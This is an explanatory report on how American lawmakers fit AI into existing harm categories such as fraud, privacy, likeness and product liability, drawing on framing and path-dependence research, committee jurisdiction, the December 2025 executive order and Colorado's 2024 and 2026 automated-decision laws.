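# Why legislators treat AI as an extension of existing harms, and what that leaves out

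## What it means to treat AI as an existing kind of harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people associate with thinking, such as recognising a face, ranking job applicants or holding a conversation. In the American states alone, lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number of the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Most AI bills treat the technology as a new means of doing something the law already forbids or controls, such as invading privacy, discriminating, deceiving consumers, selling unsafe goods or copying protected work. A few treat it as a danger of its own kind. The difference is easy to miss because both kinds are called "AI legislation". Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the press describes both a Colorado act on biased automated decisions and a California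 act on catastrophes as landmark AI laws, although their aims are completely different.

Choosing between these treatments is a matter of framing, which means presenting an issue as a particular kind of problem and so suggesting who is responsible and what the remedy is. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave the term its usual scholarly meaning, in which a frame can define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. During the cold war, American news reports often did all four when covering a foreign civil war. They presented the war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, the rebels' atheistic aggression as the wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy. Frames also leave things out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American news coverage offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, either war soon or sanctions probably followed by war,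 and rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait.

A frame shifts opinion more often than it decides it. Entman's best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers said that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it. When they said that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 percent chose it. Policy opinions seem to move less. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* recounts a 2011 experiment in which participants who read of crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order responses, while those who read of it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. Most people in both groups still favoured law and order, though the majority was smaller in the "virus" group.

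The effect can be stronger in law, because how a technology is described may determine which statute applies. A 1996 US statute shields online services from liability for what their users post. A company may get some of that protection if a court treats its chatbot as a kind of search engine, but it is responsible for the chatbot's answers if the court treats them as the company's own content.

### The parts of a harm category

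In this report, a harm category is a kind of injury that the law already recognises. Each category has six parts: an injury, a victim who can complain, a responsible party, a standard of fault, a remedy and an enforcer. Depending on the standard of fault, the victim must show that the responsible party acted intentionally, acted carelessly, or only sold the thing that did the damage.

These parts take time to assemble. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps, called naming, blaming and claiming. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation had long taken it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a ground for compensation, only when the workers came to see their condition as a problem, which was the naming step. A worker who then held the employer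 or the manufacturer responsible was blaming, and one who asked that company for a remedy was claiming. Most injuries never lead to a claim, because people don't notice them, don't connect them with anyone, or complain only to friends. An established harm category removes much of this work for the next victim, because the injury already has a name and the usual defendant is already known.

A category of harm can also fail because one part is missing. Lawyers call a harm "cognizable" when the law recognises it as suitable for intervention, and *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) shows how often American privacy claims fail because the harm isn't recognised. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that federal courts could turn away people who sue under a privacy statute without a concrete injury, even though Congress had given them a right to sue. Regulators face fewer such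 obstacles, but they have the staff for only a handful of cases a year. Legislators therefore often let individuals sue as well, and some statutes set a minimum payment that a winner receives without proving any loss. Courts have undercut these provisions too by requiring proof of harm anyway, which leaves hardly anyone able to use the statute even though it defines an injury, a wrongdoer and a remedy.

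### One cloned voice, classed four ways

Suppose a retired man gets a call from a stranger who has cloned his granddaughter's voice, using a commercial service and a clip from a video she posted. He hears what sounds like her, in tears, saying she has had an accident and needs $9,000 today, so he sends the money. This case is invented, but scammers do use the method. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, reported a crueller version. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Scams Drain Household Finances as Fraudsters Target Victims* (2026) describes growing losses among older Americans as voice cloning and similar tools make scams more convincing.

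A lawyer could classify the event in at least four ways. The details vary by state and country, and this is a rough summary of how American law treats each one.

| Classed as | Who complains | Who answers for it | What the complainant or prosecutor must show | Remedy | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The grandfather | The caller | Deliberate deception to get money | Punishment; return of the money | Police and prosecutors |
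| Privacy violation | The granddaughter | Whoever collected and processed the recording | Use of her personal data in breach of a legal duty | Damages, deletion or fines | A regulator or state attorney general; sometimes the granddaughter |
| Misuse of likeness | The granddaughter | Whoever exploited her voice | Use without her permission | An order to stop; damages | The granddaughter, in a civil court |
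| Product defect | The grandfather | The company behind the cloning service | An unreasonably unsafe design, or a missing warning | Compensation; sometimes a recall or redesign | The grandfather in court, or a product-safety regulator |

The call to the grandfather is most obviously fraud, and a skilled mimic who made it without AI would have committed the same offence. The caller is liable but may be abroad and untraceable, and the voice-cloning company is not liable for the fraud unless it knowingly helped.

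If the case is treated as a privacy harm, the victim is the granddaughter, who lost control of a recording of her voice, rather than the grandfather, who lost $9,000. She may face the objection, described by Citron and Solove, that she has suffered nothing concrete. Likeness law gives her a firmer claim to the voice itself, but it developed around people who earn money from being recognisable. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which extended artists' rights to AI-generated imitations of their voices, mainly helps the entertainment industry. The granddaughter is a student with no recording career, so damages based on the market value of her voice could be very small.

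Only product liability would focus the case on the design of the cloning service, including whether the company checked that the person whose voice it copied had agreed, and whether it could have done so cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that laws work better the more precisely lawmakers identify both the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it, and here that actor is quite possibly the company. But product liability developed largely around physical injuries, many American courts reject product claims for purely financial loss, and it is not always clear that an online service is a "product".

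Several of these claims can proceed together. But a legislature that writes a bill under one heading will usually put the new duty on whoever is already responsible under that heading. A fraud bill raises the caller's sentence, while a product bill requires the company to act before the call takes place.

### Models, training and deployment

The product claim is also complicated because the cloning company may not have built the AI inside its service, and AI statutes often impose different duties on the firm that makes a model and the firm that puts it to use. Reading these statutes requires knowing a few technical terms.

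A model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. During training, the developer runs examples such as text, images or recorded speech through the function, and a procedure gradually changes the numbers to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. Deployment is the use of the trained model. The developer may offer it to the public, license it to other firms that build services on it (statutes tend to call these firms "deployers"), or use it only within the company, which is called internal deployment.

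When a firm trains a program to rank job applicants, a legislator can say in advance that it might harm rejected candidates through discrimination. A general-purpose model, by contrast, has no single stated use. The same model can draft letters, write software and keep a lonely teenager company. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are known as frontier models. Other firms can adapt a general-purpose model to purposes its developer never considered, and as *AI is Like…* observes, an error in the underlying model can pass into every specialised version. Curl and Rozenshtein compare an AI model with an electric motor, whose safety depends on what someone builds around it. The comparison helps explain why harm categories, which are mostly defined by use, apply more easily to the firm that sells a hiring tool than to the firm that trained the underlying model.

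### Four things a legislature can do

When a new technology arrives, a legislature can leave regulators and courts to decide how existing law applies to it. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the called person's consent. Goodwin's *FCC Confirms AI-Generated Robocall Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA* (2024) notes that the act defines neither "artificial" nor "prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, ruled unanimously that a voice generated by AI counts as artificial. The law firm Cooley's *FCC* (2024) explains that the ruling took effect at once because the commission said it was "clarifying" and "confirming" its rules, not making new ones.

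That was quick and did not require a vote in Congress, but it kept the old law's test along with its wording. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FCC Requires Consent for AI-Generated Cloned Voice Calls* (2024), callers need prior express consent, and state attorneys general can seek damages from those who lack it. An honest sales call in a cloned voice can therefore break the rule, because the test is whether the person consented to the call, not whether anyone was deceived. The grandfather gains another legal claim, but he still cannot find the caller.

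Amending an existing statute can extend it to AI without changing who it protects, what remedies it offers or who enforces it. California's Assembly Bill 1008 did this for privacy by making clear that the state's consumer privacy act covers personal information that an AI system outputs. Such an amendment removes an argument defendants might otherwise have made in court, that the statute doesn't apply to AI.

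A legislature may prefer a narrow law for one use of AI. California's Senate Bill 243 covers companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or intimacy, and addresses fears about psychological harm to users, especially children. Such a law can fit its duties closely to one product, but it does little about the same model in a different product.

Finally, lawmakers can create a new category of risk. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, concerns catastrophic risk, which recent AI laws define in varying terms as the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, or face civil penalties. These duties do not require a victim, one of the six parts of a harm category, because they apply before anyone is hurt or complains. Curl and Rozenshtein see the appeal of prevention where a harm is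 hard or impossible to reverse, but they note that lawmakers must then predict the harm, and a rule based on a prediction may cover too much, especially for a technology with so many uses.

Which of these four courses is easiest depends on the law already in place. This is an example of path dependence, the tendency of earlier choices to make similar later choices easier and departures from them harder. Railways are the standard example. According to the economic-history article *Path Dependence*, new lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers favoured another, because trains could then run straight through.

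Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds, and after a second red it rises to three quarters. After many draws, the proportion of red balls settles at a level that nobody could have predicted and that depends mostly on the first few draws.

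Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, argues that under a system of precedent each decision makes it more likely that the next will take a particular form. Bell, in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, adds that the past influences both whether the law intervenes in a problem and which concepts it uses when it does. Bell also argues that an approach is harder to change the more other parts of the law depend on it. Pierson says explicitly that a path-dependent process can lock in an outcome worse than one that was available at the start, so the long life of a harm category is weak evidence that it suits AI.

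## Why legislators reach for categories they already have

Path dependence is one explanation for why lawmakers return to familiar kinds of harm, but several other forces would push them the same way even if past choices didn't constrain them. These forces are hard for outsiders to tell apart, because a committee chair who calls a chatbot a consumer product may be reasoning by analogy, defending the committee's jurisdiction and thinking about the next election at once.

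### Analogy

Lawyers usually approach a new problem by looking for an old one that resembles it, asking whether the resemblance matters, and then applying the old rule. Legislators often draft the same way. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* gives several reasons. People tend to see a new technology through things they already know, and they feel more comfortable with the law they have. Extending that law often takes less work than writing a new one. An analogy also lets people agree on a result without agreeing on the principle behind it. Two legislators may disagree about how far the state should supervise private conversation and still agree that a talking AI toy needs a warning label, because other toys carry them.

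Maas collects 55 analogies for AI, from electricity and weapons to slaves, aliens and "autocomplete on steroids". He argues that such comparisons influence policy at five stages: what inventors build, what scholars study, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers describe those problems, and how legislatures and courts respond. In the early 2000s, the idea of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its own model. Campaigners strengthened the case for banning blinding lasers by emphasizing the injuries the lasers cause, but the same approach has been less effective against "killer robots". American judges in the mid-2000s tended to treat search engines like newspaper editorials in censorship cases.

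The most important analogy for AI bills is probably the product. A legislator who thinks of an AI system as a product already has a body of safety law to apply. Maas warns that this law may not address risks that arise while a developer is still building the system, and that it is poorly suited to injuries to fundamental rights.

Most of this evidence consists of case histories in which an analogy and a policy appear together, and it is often unclear which came first. A senator who already wants a licensing scheme can compare AI to nuclear power to justify it. Lawyers have also likened autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, with different legal consequences each time, so something else has to explain why one comparison prevails. Maas also cites a finding that points away from familiar harms. Krafft and colleagues found that policymakers tend to define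 AI by its likeness to human performance, while researchers prefer technical definitions, and they suggest that the policymakers' habit may draw attention to future threats.

### Reused definitions and copied bills

Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions under which a choice becomes more attractive as more people make it. They are high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations about what others will do next. All four apply fairly well to the wording of statutes. Suppose one state has spent two years negotiating a definition of "automated decision". Legislators elsewhere can copy it with little work, and lawyers and regulators are already learning how to apply it. Companies that operate in several states would rather comply with one definition than with five. A legislator who expects other states to adopt the wording has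 a reason to back it early, even over a better version that other states might not adopt.

States copy one another's AI laws. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes how New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, on condition that an amendment would make it nearly identical to California's law. A Massachusetts bill then reproduced the shared text. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that most of the companion chatbot laws states enacted in the first half of 2026 also build on two from California and New York.

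But California's frontier law concerns a new category, catastrophic risk, and legislators elsewhere copied it as readily as they copied older kinds of law. Increasing returns therefore better explain why a second state follows the first than why the first state chose an old category. Privacy and consumer law have the advantage of several decades in which other statutes, agencies and careers have grown up around them. Legislators also copy less closely than the Massachusetts example suggests. Most of the other frontier bills of early 2026 added provisions of their own, such as outside audits in Michigan and child-protection plans in Utah.

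The economists Liebowitz and Margolis raise a standard objection to arguments of this kind. They hold that people rarely get stuck with a choice they could have known was worse, because investors profit by spotting the better one. If nobody could have known, they add, it makes little sense to call the result inefficient. Pierson replies that this may be true of typewriters and video recorders but applies poorly to politics, where nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for it. A firm with a bad product loses customers, but a bad statute has no competitor, and voters can seldom tell which of many laws caused a problem. People also interpret what they learn through their existing view of politics, so mistakes can survive for years.

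Pierson's reply is persuasive for AI, because nobody profits from drafting a better definition of harm. Still, not every AI law is hard to change. Colorado enacted a broad act on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and Brennen reports that the state significantly narrowed it in 2026. Other laws and businesses had evidently not come to depend on the act in those two years.

Legislators also have reason to reuse wording that judges have already interpreted, because they know roughly how courts will apply it. Hathaway distinguishes three kinds of path dependence in judge-made law: increasing returns; an evolutionary kind, in which law changes in bursts but always builds on earlier law; and a sequencing kind, in which the order of decisions affects which of several competing options wins. Hathaway thinks the drawbacks of path dependence can be serious enough that courts should sometimes relax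 their duty to follow precedent.

Precedent may constrain judges less than this account implies. In the *NYU Law Review*, Lindquist and Cross examined more than 700 decisions by five federal appeals courts on a single phrase, "under color of" state law, which helps determine when people can sue over violations of their rights. The decisions spanned the thirty years after the Supreme Court made such suits easier in 1961. The influence of precedent held steady or grew at first, then declined as decisions accumulated, plausibly because a judge with hundreds to choose from can find support for either side. If so, precedent may constrain judges most in early AI cases, when they have few rulings to follow. Legislators face no such constraint, because they can repeal what their predecessors enacted.

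### Committee territory

Before the US House of Representatives votes on a bill, the bill normally goes to a committee, which can rewrite it or let it die. The House's written rules list the subjects each committee controls, but may not include a new one. King (1994), in *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions*, explains that the parliamentarians, unelected officials who advise the House on procedure, then have a day to choose a committee. They look for where "the weight of the bill" lies, so that it goes to members who know a related subject. Their choice becomes a binding precedent for later bills on the same subject.

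A committee chair who wants a new subject therefore has good reason to describe it as a version of something the committee already handles. The House Commerce Committee acquired health policy in this way. It began with trade and shipping, which led to bills on safe navigation and seaport quarantines. In 1798 Congress acted through the committee to create a Marine Hospital Service to oversee quarantines. The service later put hospitals along rivers where steamboat boilers were likely to explode, and when yellow fever and cholera spread, it was the only federal health organisation able to help. By 1900 the committee had broad control of health bills, though the written rules did not mention health until 1946.

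King read summaries of House Commerce Committee hearings from 1947 to 1990 and found 133 issues over which the committee had gained jurisdiction. Of these, 110 (83 percent) came up in connection with a bill on a subject the committee already controlled. King chose Commerce because people in Washington regarded it as the most expansionist House committee, so its rate of growth is not typical, though he thinks other committees use the same tactics. Most American AI laws originate in state legislatures, most of which assign bills to committees in a similar way.

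In early 2026 the same committee, now called Energy and Commerce, was considering a bill that would make chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. This is in effect a labelling rule, and the committee had moved into consumer protection in the 1950s partly through product labelling. The match suggests, but does not establish, that the sponsors wrote the bill with a committee in mind. *Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes* (De Figueiredo, 2011) presents a formal model in which legislators do this, proposing something other than the policy they most want in order to gain jurisdiction. The paper examines the idea using bills on intellectual property on the internet.

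Since 1975 the House has been able to send one bill to several committees, but King found that each committee then works only on the parts within its own jurisdiction. A bill on catastrophic AI risk might go to one committee for its effects on commerce and another for its effects on scientific research, with neither responsible for the risk as a whole.

Committee boundaries move, however, which limits how much they can explain. *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress* (Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert, 1993) followed a series of issues through committee hearings. It found that particular committees were biased in how they treated an issue, but that new committees often claimed the issue once people had begun to describe it differently. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, by Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, argues that chairs can use hearings with no bill under discussion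 to claim a new subject, because the rules on who may hold them are looser.

The way people describe a technology can change greatly. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), Baumgartner and Jones recall that Americans in 1955 expected civilian nuclear power to supply electricity "too cheap to meter", but saw it as dangerous two decades later. Baumgartner and Jones studied eight issues, including pesticides, smoking and car safety, and argue that different political institutions can accept different definitions of the same issue at the same time. An advocate whose description of AI fails in one committee can therefore try another committee, a state legislature or a regulator. The US Congress's referral precedents cannot explain why the European Union and China also built on existing law, though each started from a different body of it.

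### Victims and votes

A mother whose son came to harm after months of talking to a chatbot can testify at a hearing, and a legislator can name a bill after him. If the bill passes, voters know whom it was for. No one can give such testimony about a catastrophe that has not happened, and a legislator who helps prevent one will struggle to prove it at the next election. Pierson counts politicians' short time horizons among the reasons politics is slow to leave a bad path. According to King's *Turf Wars*, electoral advantage also motivates some contests over committee territory.

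State laws in 2026 broadly fit this explanation. States run by each party passed laws on companion chatbots, which raise fears about children and self-harm. Legislators also acted on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, where the concern is people's monthly electricity bills. Oklahoma, for example, passed the Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act. Laws on frontier models moved much more slowly.

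Yet identifiable victims are not enough to get a law passed. Algorithmic discrimination has real victims among job applicants and tenants, but Brennen describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protection against it. This may be partly because applicants seldom learn that software was responsible, and so do not complain. Victims are not strictly necessary either, since California and New York both legislated on catastrophic risk without any. Their presence probably affects how fast a bill moves more than whether it can pass. A fairer test would compare similar bills that differ mainly in whether an injured person came forward.

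### Existing enforcers and the First Amendment

A new legal duty has little effect unless someone enforces it. Setting up an agency takes money, staff and usually a fight over its powers, whereas state attorneys general already prosecute deceptive business practices. Many state bills on personalised pricing, in which a seller uses data about a customer to decide what to charge, simply declare some forms of it a deceptive practice. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan conclude that legislators in general are still using a consumer-protection model for AI.

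Past enforcement also narrows what an agency does next. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence* applies this idea to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection regulator, which has developed its privacy rules case by case. The FTC can act against deception, such as a false promise about how a company uses data, and against unfairness, which covers some harmful practices even where nobody was misled. It has used its deception power far more, and the essay argues that this cautious record may now permit only small steps. The unfairness power leaves more room, but political opposition had limited its use. Recent attempts to police the ethical use of algorithms relied on unfairness and became possible only under a new commissioner. An existing enforcer can therefore apply an old category more broadly, but may stop doing so when its leadership changes.

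Constitutional law gives legislators another reason to favour some headings over others. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech and to compel companies to speak. Courts allow more regulation of misleading commercial statements than of truthful ones, which makes "deception" an attractive heading for a bill about chatbots. But laws under familiar headings can still face First Amendment challenges. New York's 2025 law on personalised pricing required sellers to tell customers about the practice, a typical consumer-protection duty, and the National Retail Federation challenged it on those grounds. By early 2026 the case had reached a federal appeals court. The First Amendment seems to threaten disclosure duties under any heading, so it is weak evidence that legislators generally prefer old categories.

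### Industry and the regulation of uses

A company that builds AI models has an interest in rules about how people use them, because such rules place most of the duties on its customers. These include hospitals, employers and banks, many of which already have compliance departments. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, urged Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Baumgartner and Jones describe a more general process, in which an industry and friendly officials build institutions that protect the industry, often while the public is still enthusiastic about a new technology. They cite the nuclear, pesticide and tobacco industries, all of which eventually lost much of that protection.

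Businesses disagree about this, however. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed that a new agency license the most capable models. Retailers have challenged a rule about use in court because the duty falls on them. People with no stake in the matter can also reach IBM's position on the merits, as Curl and Rozenshtein's comparison of a model with an electric motor suggests. Even if use-based laws suit an industry, that is weak evidence that lobbying produced them. To show that it did, a researcher would need to find bills that began with duties on developers and lost them after companies objected.

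### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered onerous. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. It also directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt, or displace, conflicting state AI laws. That draft was to spare otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on data centres (with an exception for general permitting reforms) and on state governments' own use of AI. The order created something close to a test of these explanations, because if legislators choose topics by which laws are likely to survive, the mix of state laws should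 have moved towards the topics Trump proposed to protect.

The protection applied only to the proposed federal law, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety statute. Trump also asked for a list of state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That list could include laws requiring chatbot notices as well as those requiring safety reports on frontier models. Still, a state legislator could reasonably have concluded that some topics were safer to legislate on than others. Brennen's analysis shows what states had done by July 1, 2026.

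| Topic | Would the proposed federal law spare it? | State laws in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety, mainly companion chatbots | Yes | 14 laws on companion chatbots, after two in 2025 |
| Data centres | Yes, with an exception for permitting | 28 laws, against 27 by the same date in 2025, but with more restrictions |
| Consumer protection | Not listed | Growth under both parties, including at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI |
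| Broad algorithmic discrimination | Not listed; Trump criticised Colorado's law by name | Near total collapse |
| Frontier models | Not listed | One bill passed by legislators, in Illinois; a narrow whistleblower law in Connecticut |

The order seemed to work, since chatbot laws multiplied and the kind of law Trump had singled out nearly disappeared. Brennen thinks federal pressure helped shape what states enacted, and that the order's listed exceptions may have softened its chilling effect. But he also says child safety and data centres would probably have drawn much attention without the order.

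The timing calls for caution because both trends had started earlier. In 2025, California and New York enacted their chatbot laws, and states began to move from tax breaks for data centres to controls on them. Republican senators also proposed a moratorium on state AI laws that year, so 2025 is a poor baseline for what states would do without federal pressure. Trump's advisers may even have spared child safety because it was already popular with both parties, which would reverse cause and effect.

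A deterrent should also have worked best on the states with most to fear, and there is little sign that it did. By July, 61 percent of states under full Republican control had enacted AI laws, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control, a small difference. The comparison by broadband funding depends on California, which had not yet acted but was widely expected to. States that had enacted AI laws averaged $742 million in funding and the others averaged $921 million, as one would expect if larger grants made legislators careful. Moving California into the first group changes the averages to $874 million and $780 million, so the states with AI laws would have the larger grants.

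The order applied to every state at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Better evidence would come from bills filed before December 11 and then amended, or from sponsors who explained why they had dropped one topic for another. The growth of consumer protection is the hardest result to attribute to the order, because Trump did not list it among the topics to spare, yet both Republican and Democratic states expanded it, using powers that long predate commercial chatbots.

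## Privacy and discrimination law as the model for automated decisions

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or strongly influence, decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. When American legislators began to regulate it broadly, they borrowed from older discrimination and privacy laws. They took their definition of harm from discrimination law, as worse treatment because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Most of the procedure came from privacy law, including notices to the people affected and a right to correct their records. Colorado combined the two in 2024, and in 2026 it kept much of the procedure but dropped most of what it had added on discrimination.

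### From records to decisions

The procedure dates back to 1973, when an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed what became the Fair Information Practice Principles, in response to the growing use of computers to store personal records. Under these principles, no organisation may keep a secret system of records on people. Individuals can find out what information an organisation holds about them and how it uses that information, prevent uses they did not agree to, and correct mistakes. The organisation must keep the data reliable and guard against misuse. Because these principles all concern the record, someone whose file is accurate has no obvious complaint under them, however harshly a lender judges its contents.

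Credit law already dealt with the decision itself. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender or employer that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them so. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a study for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, describes the act as an early version of today's AI disclosure laws.

The European Union went further with its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented, but it must then usually let the person contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Other articles give people the right to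 access and correct their data, and require firms to assess the impact of high-risk processing before they begin.

The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer could avoid the rule by having a clerk glance at each score and saying that a person had decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

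American states adopted much of the European wording. Colorado's privacy statute of 2021 lets residents opt out of profiling (automated evaluation of a person) when it contributes to decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". The Colorado AI Act of 2024 uses almost the same words to help define which decisions it covers. The phrase passed from a European data law into a state privacy law and then into an AI law within about eight years, which is unusually clear evidence of copying.

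### The Colorado act of 2024

The Colorado AI Act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), made Colorado the first state to restrict private companies' use of AI broadly, according to the National Law Review. The act covered software, such as a program a large company bought to rank job applicants, if the software made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision". A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, someone got education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

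A ranking was a substantial factor if it helped with the decision and could change the outcome. The company could not avoid the act by having a manager make the final choice, as it might have hoped to do under the GDPR's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under the act, the software was a high-risk system, a term the EU's AI Act also uses. Calculators, spam filters and spreadsheets fell outside the definition unless they were also a substantial factor in a decision.

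The company that sold the software, the "developer", had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. A rule that applies to everyone can have an unlawful impact if it shuts out one group more often without sufficient justification. An example might be a ranking that marks applicants down for gaps in employment and so rejects more women. The developer also had to summarize the training data for its customers, disclose the system's known limitations and explain how it had tested for bias. If it found that the system had probably caused discrimination, it had ninety days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of.

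The employer, as the "deployer", owed the same reasonable care. It also had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment each year and after any substantial change to the system, and check yearly that the system wasn't discriminating. A company that met these and the act's other requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to rebut that presumption in court.

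JD Supra's *Colorado Passes Consumer Protection Law* points out that the discrimination was already illegal. The act added a duty to look for it. Under older law, the woman would have had to suspect discrimination and complain, but the act required the employer to examine its system even if no one had complained.

She would also have gained several rights from privacy and credit law. The employer had to tell her about the system before the decision. If it then rejected her, it had to give her the principal reasons, the system's part in them, and the type and source of the data. It also had to let her correct wrong data and appeal, with a human reviewer if technically feasible. The first notice had to mention the opt-out in Colorado's privacy statute where it applied. Legislators had borrowed that right from a law about customers for one that was partly about workers, and it would not have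 applied to her because the privacy statute excludes job applicants from its definition of a consumer.

The enacted act (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) exempted many deployers with fewer than fifty employees from the programme, the assessment and a public statement about their systems, but not from the notices and appeals. Only the attorney general could enforce it. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) also required developers of general-purpose models to keep certain documents, including a policy for complying with copyright law. The final act omitted these duties.

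### Delay and revision

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect in February 2026. Attempts to amend it in 2025 failed, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Legislators instead postponed the effective date to June 30, 2026. A federal lawsuit followed. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. Attorney General Phil Weiser promised not to enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

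Polis signed that replacement on May 14, 2026. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), growing concern about overregulation led Colorado to set up a bipartisan committee, whose report recommended the changes. The 2024 act never took effect, so there is no record of how well it worked.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. It covers "automated decision-making technology", a category limited to technology that processes personal data as defined in the state's privacy statute. The technology must "materially influence" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The list of areas no longer includes legal services. This time the legislators stated that "consumer" includes employees and job applicants, which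 fixes the mismatch that would have denied the Denver applicant her opt-out, but the new law contains no opt-out.

Under Colorado's amended AI law, an employer can now give job applicants the first notice by posting it prominently or linking to it where people apply. If the employer rejects an applicant, it has thirty days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The law no longer explicitly requires the employer to give the principal reasons, although a rejected borrower can still get them under federal credit law. The applicant can correct inaccurate personal data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", and can ask for a human to reconsider to the extent that this is "commercially reasonable". *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes a duty to show customers all the data AI used to refuse a loan. The law requires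 banks to provide only the types, categories and sources of the data, with instructions for requesting the data itself.

Colorado's 2026 act drops the duty of reasonable care against discrimination and the requirement for impact assessments. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) treats this as a retreat. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the law now focuses on the outcomes AI systems produce instead of on the technology. That argument has some merit. The act confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under existing discrimination law, and directs courts to divide fault between them. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, which gives software vendors a reason to test their products, since they can't pass their liability on to customers.

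But liability depends on someone bringing a case, and discrimination by a ranking system is hard to detect from one rejection. The Denver applicant can learn that software ranked her low, but her notice won't show whether it ranked most women low. The yearly assessment was the part of the 2024 act most likely to reveal such a pattern. DLA Piper therefore seems right about prevention, even if the rules on who pays have improved.

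Enforcement will also be modest. The attorney general normally has to give a company sixty days to correct a violation before suing, a requirement that expires in 2030. Individuals can't sue under the act. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the act's first year, assuming the work would need an extra two-fifths of one full-time employee.

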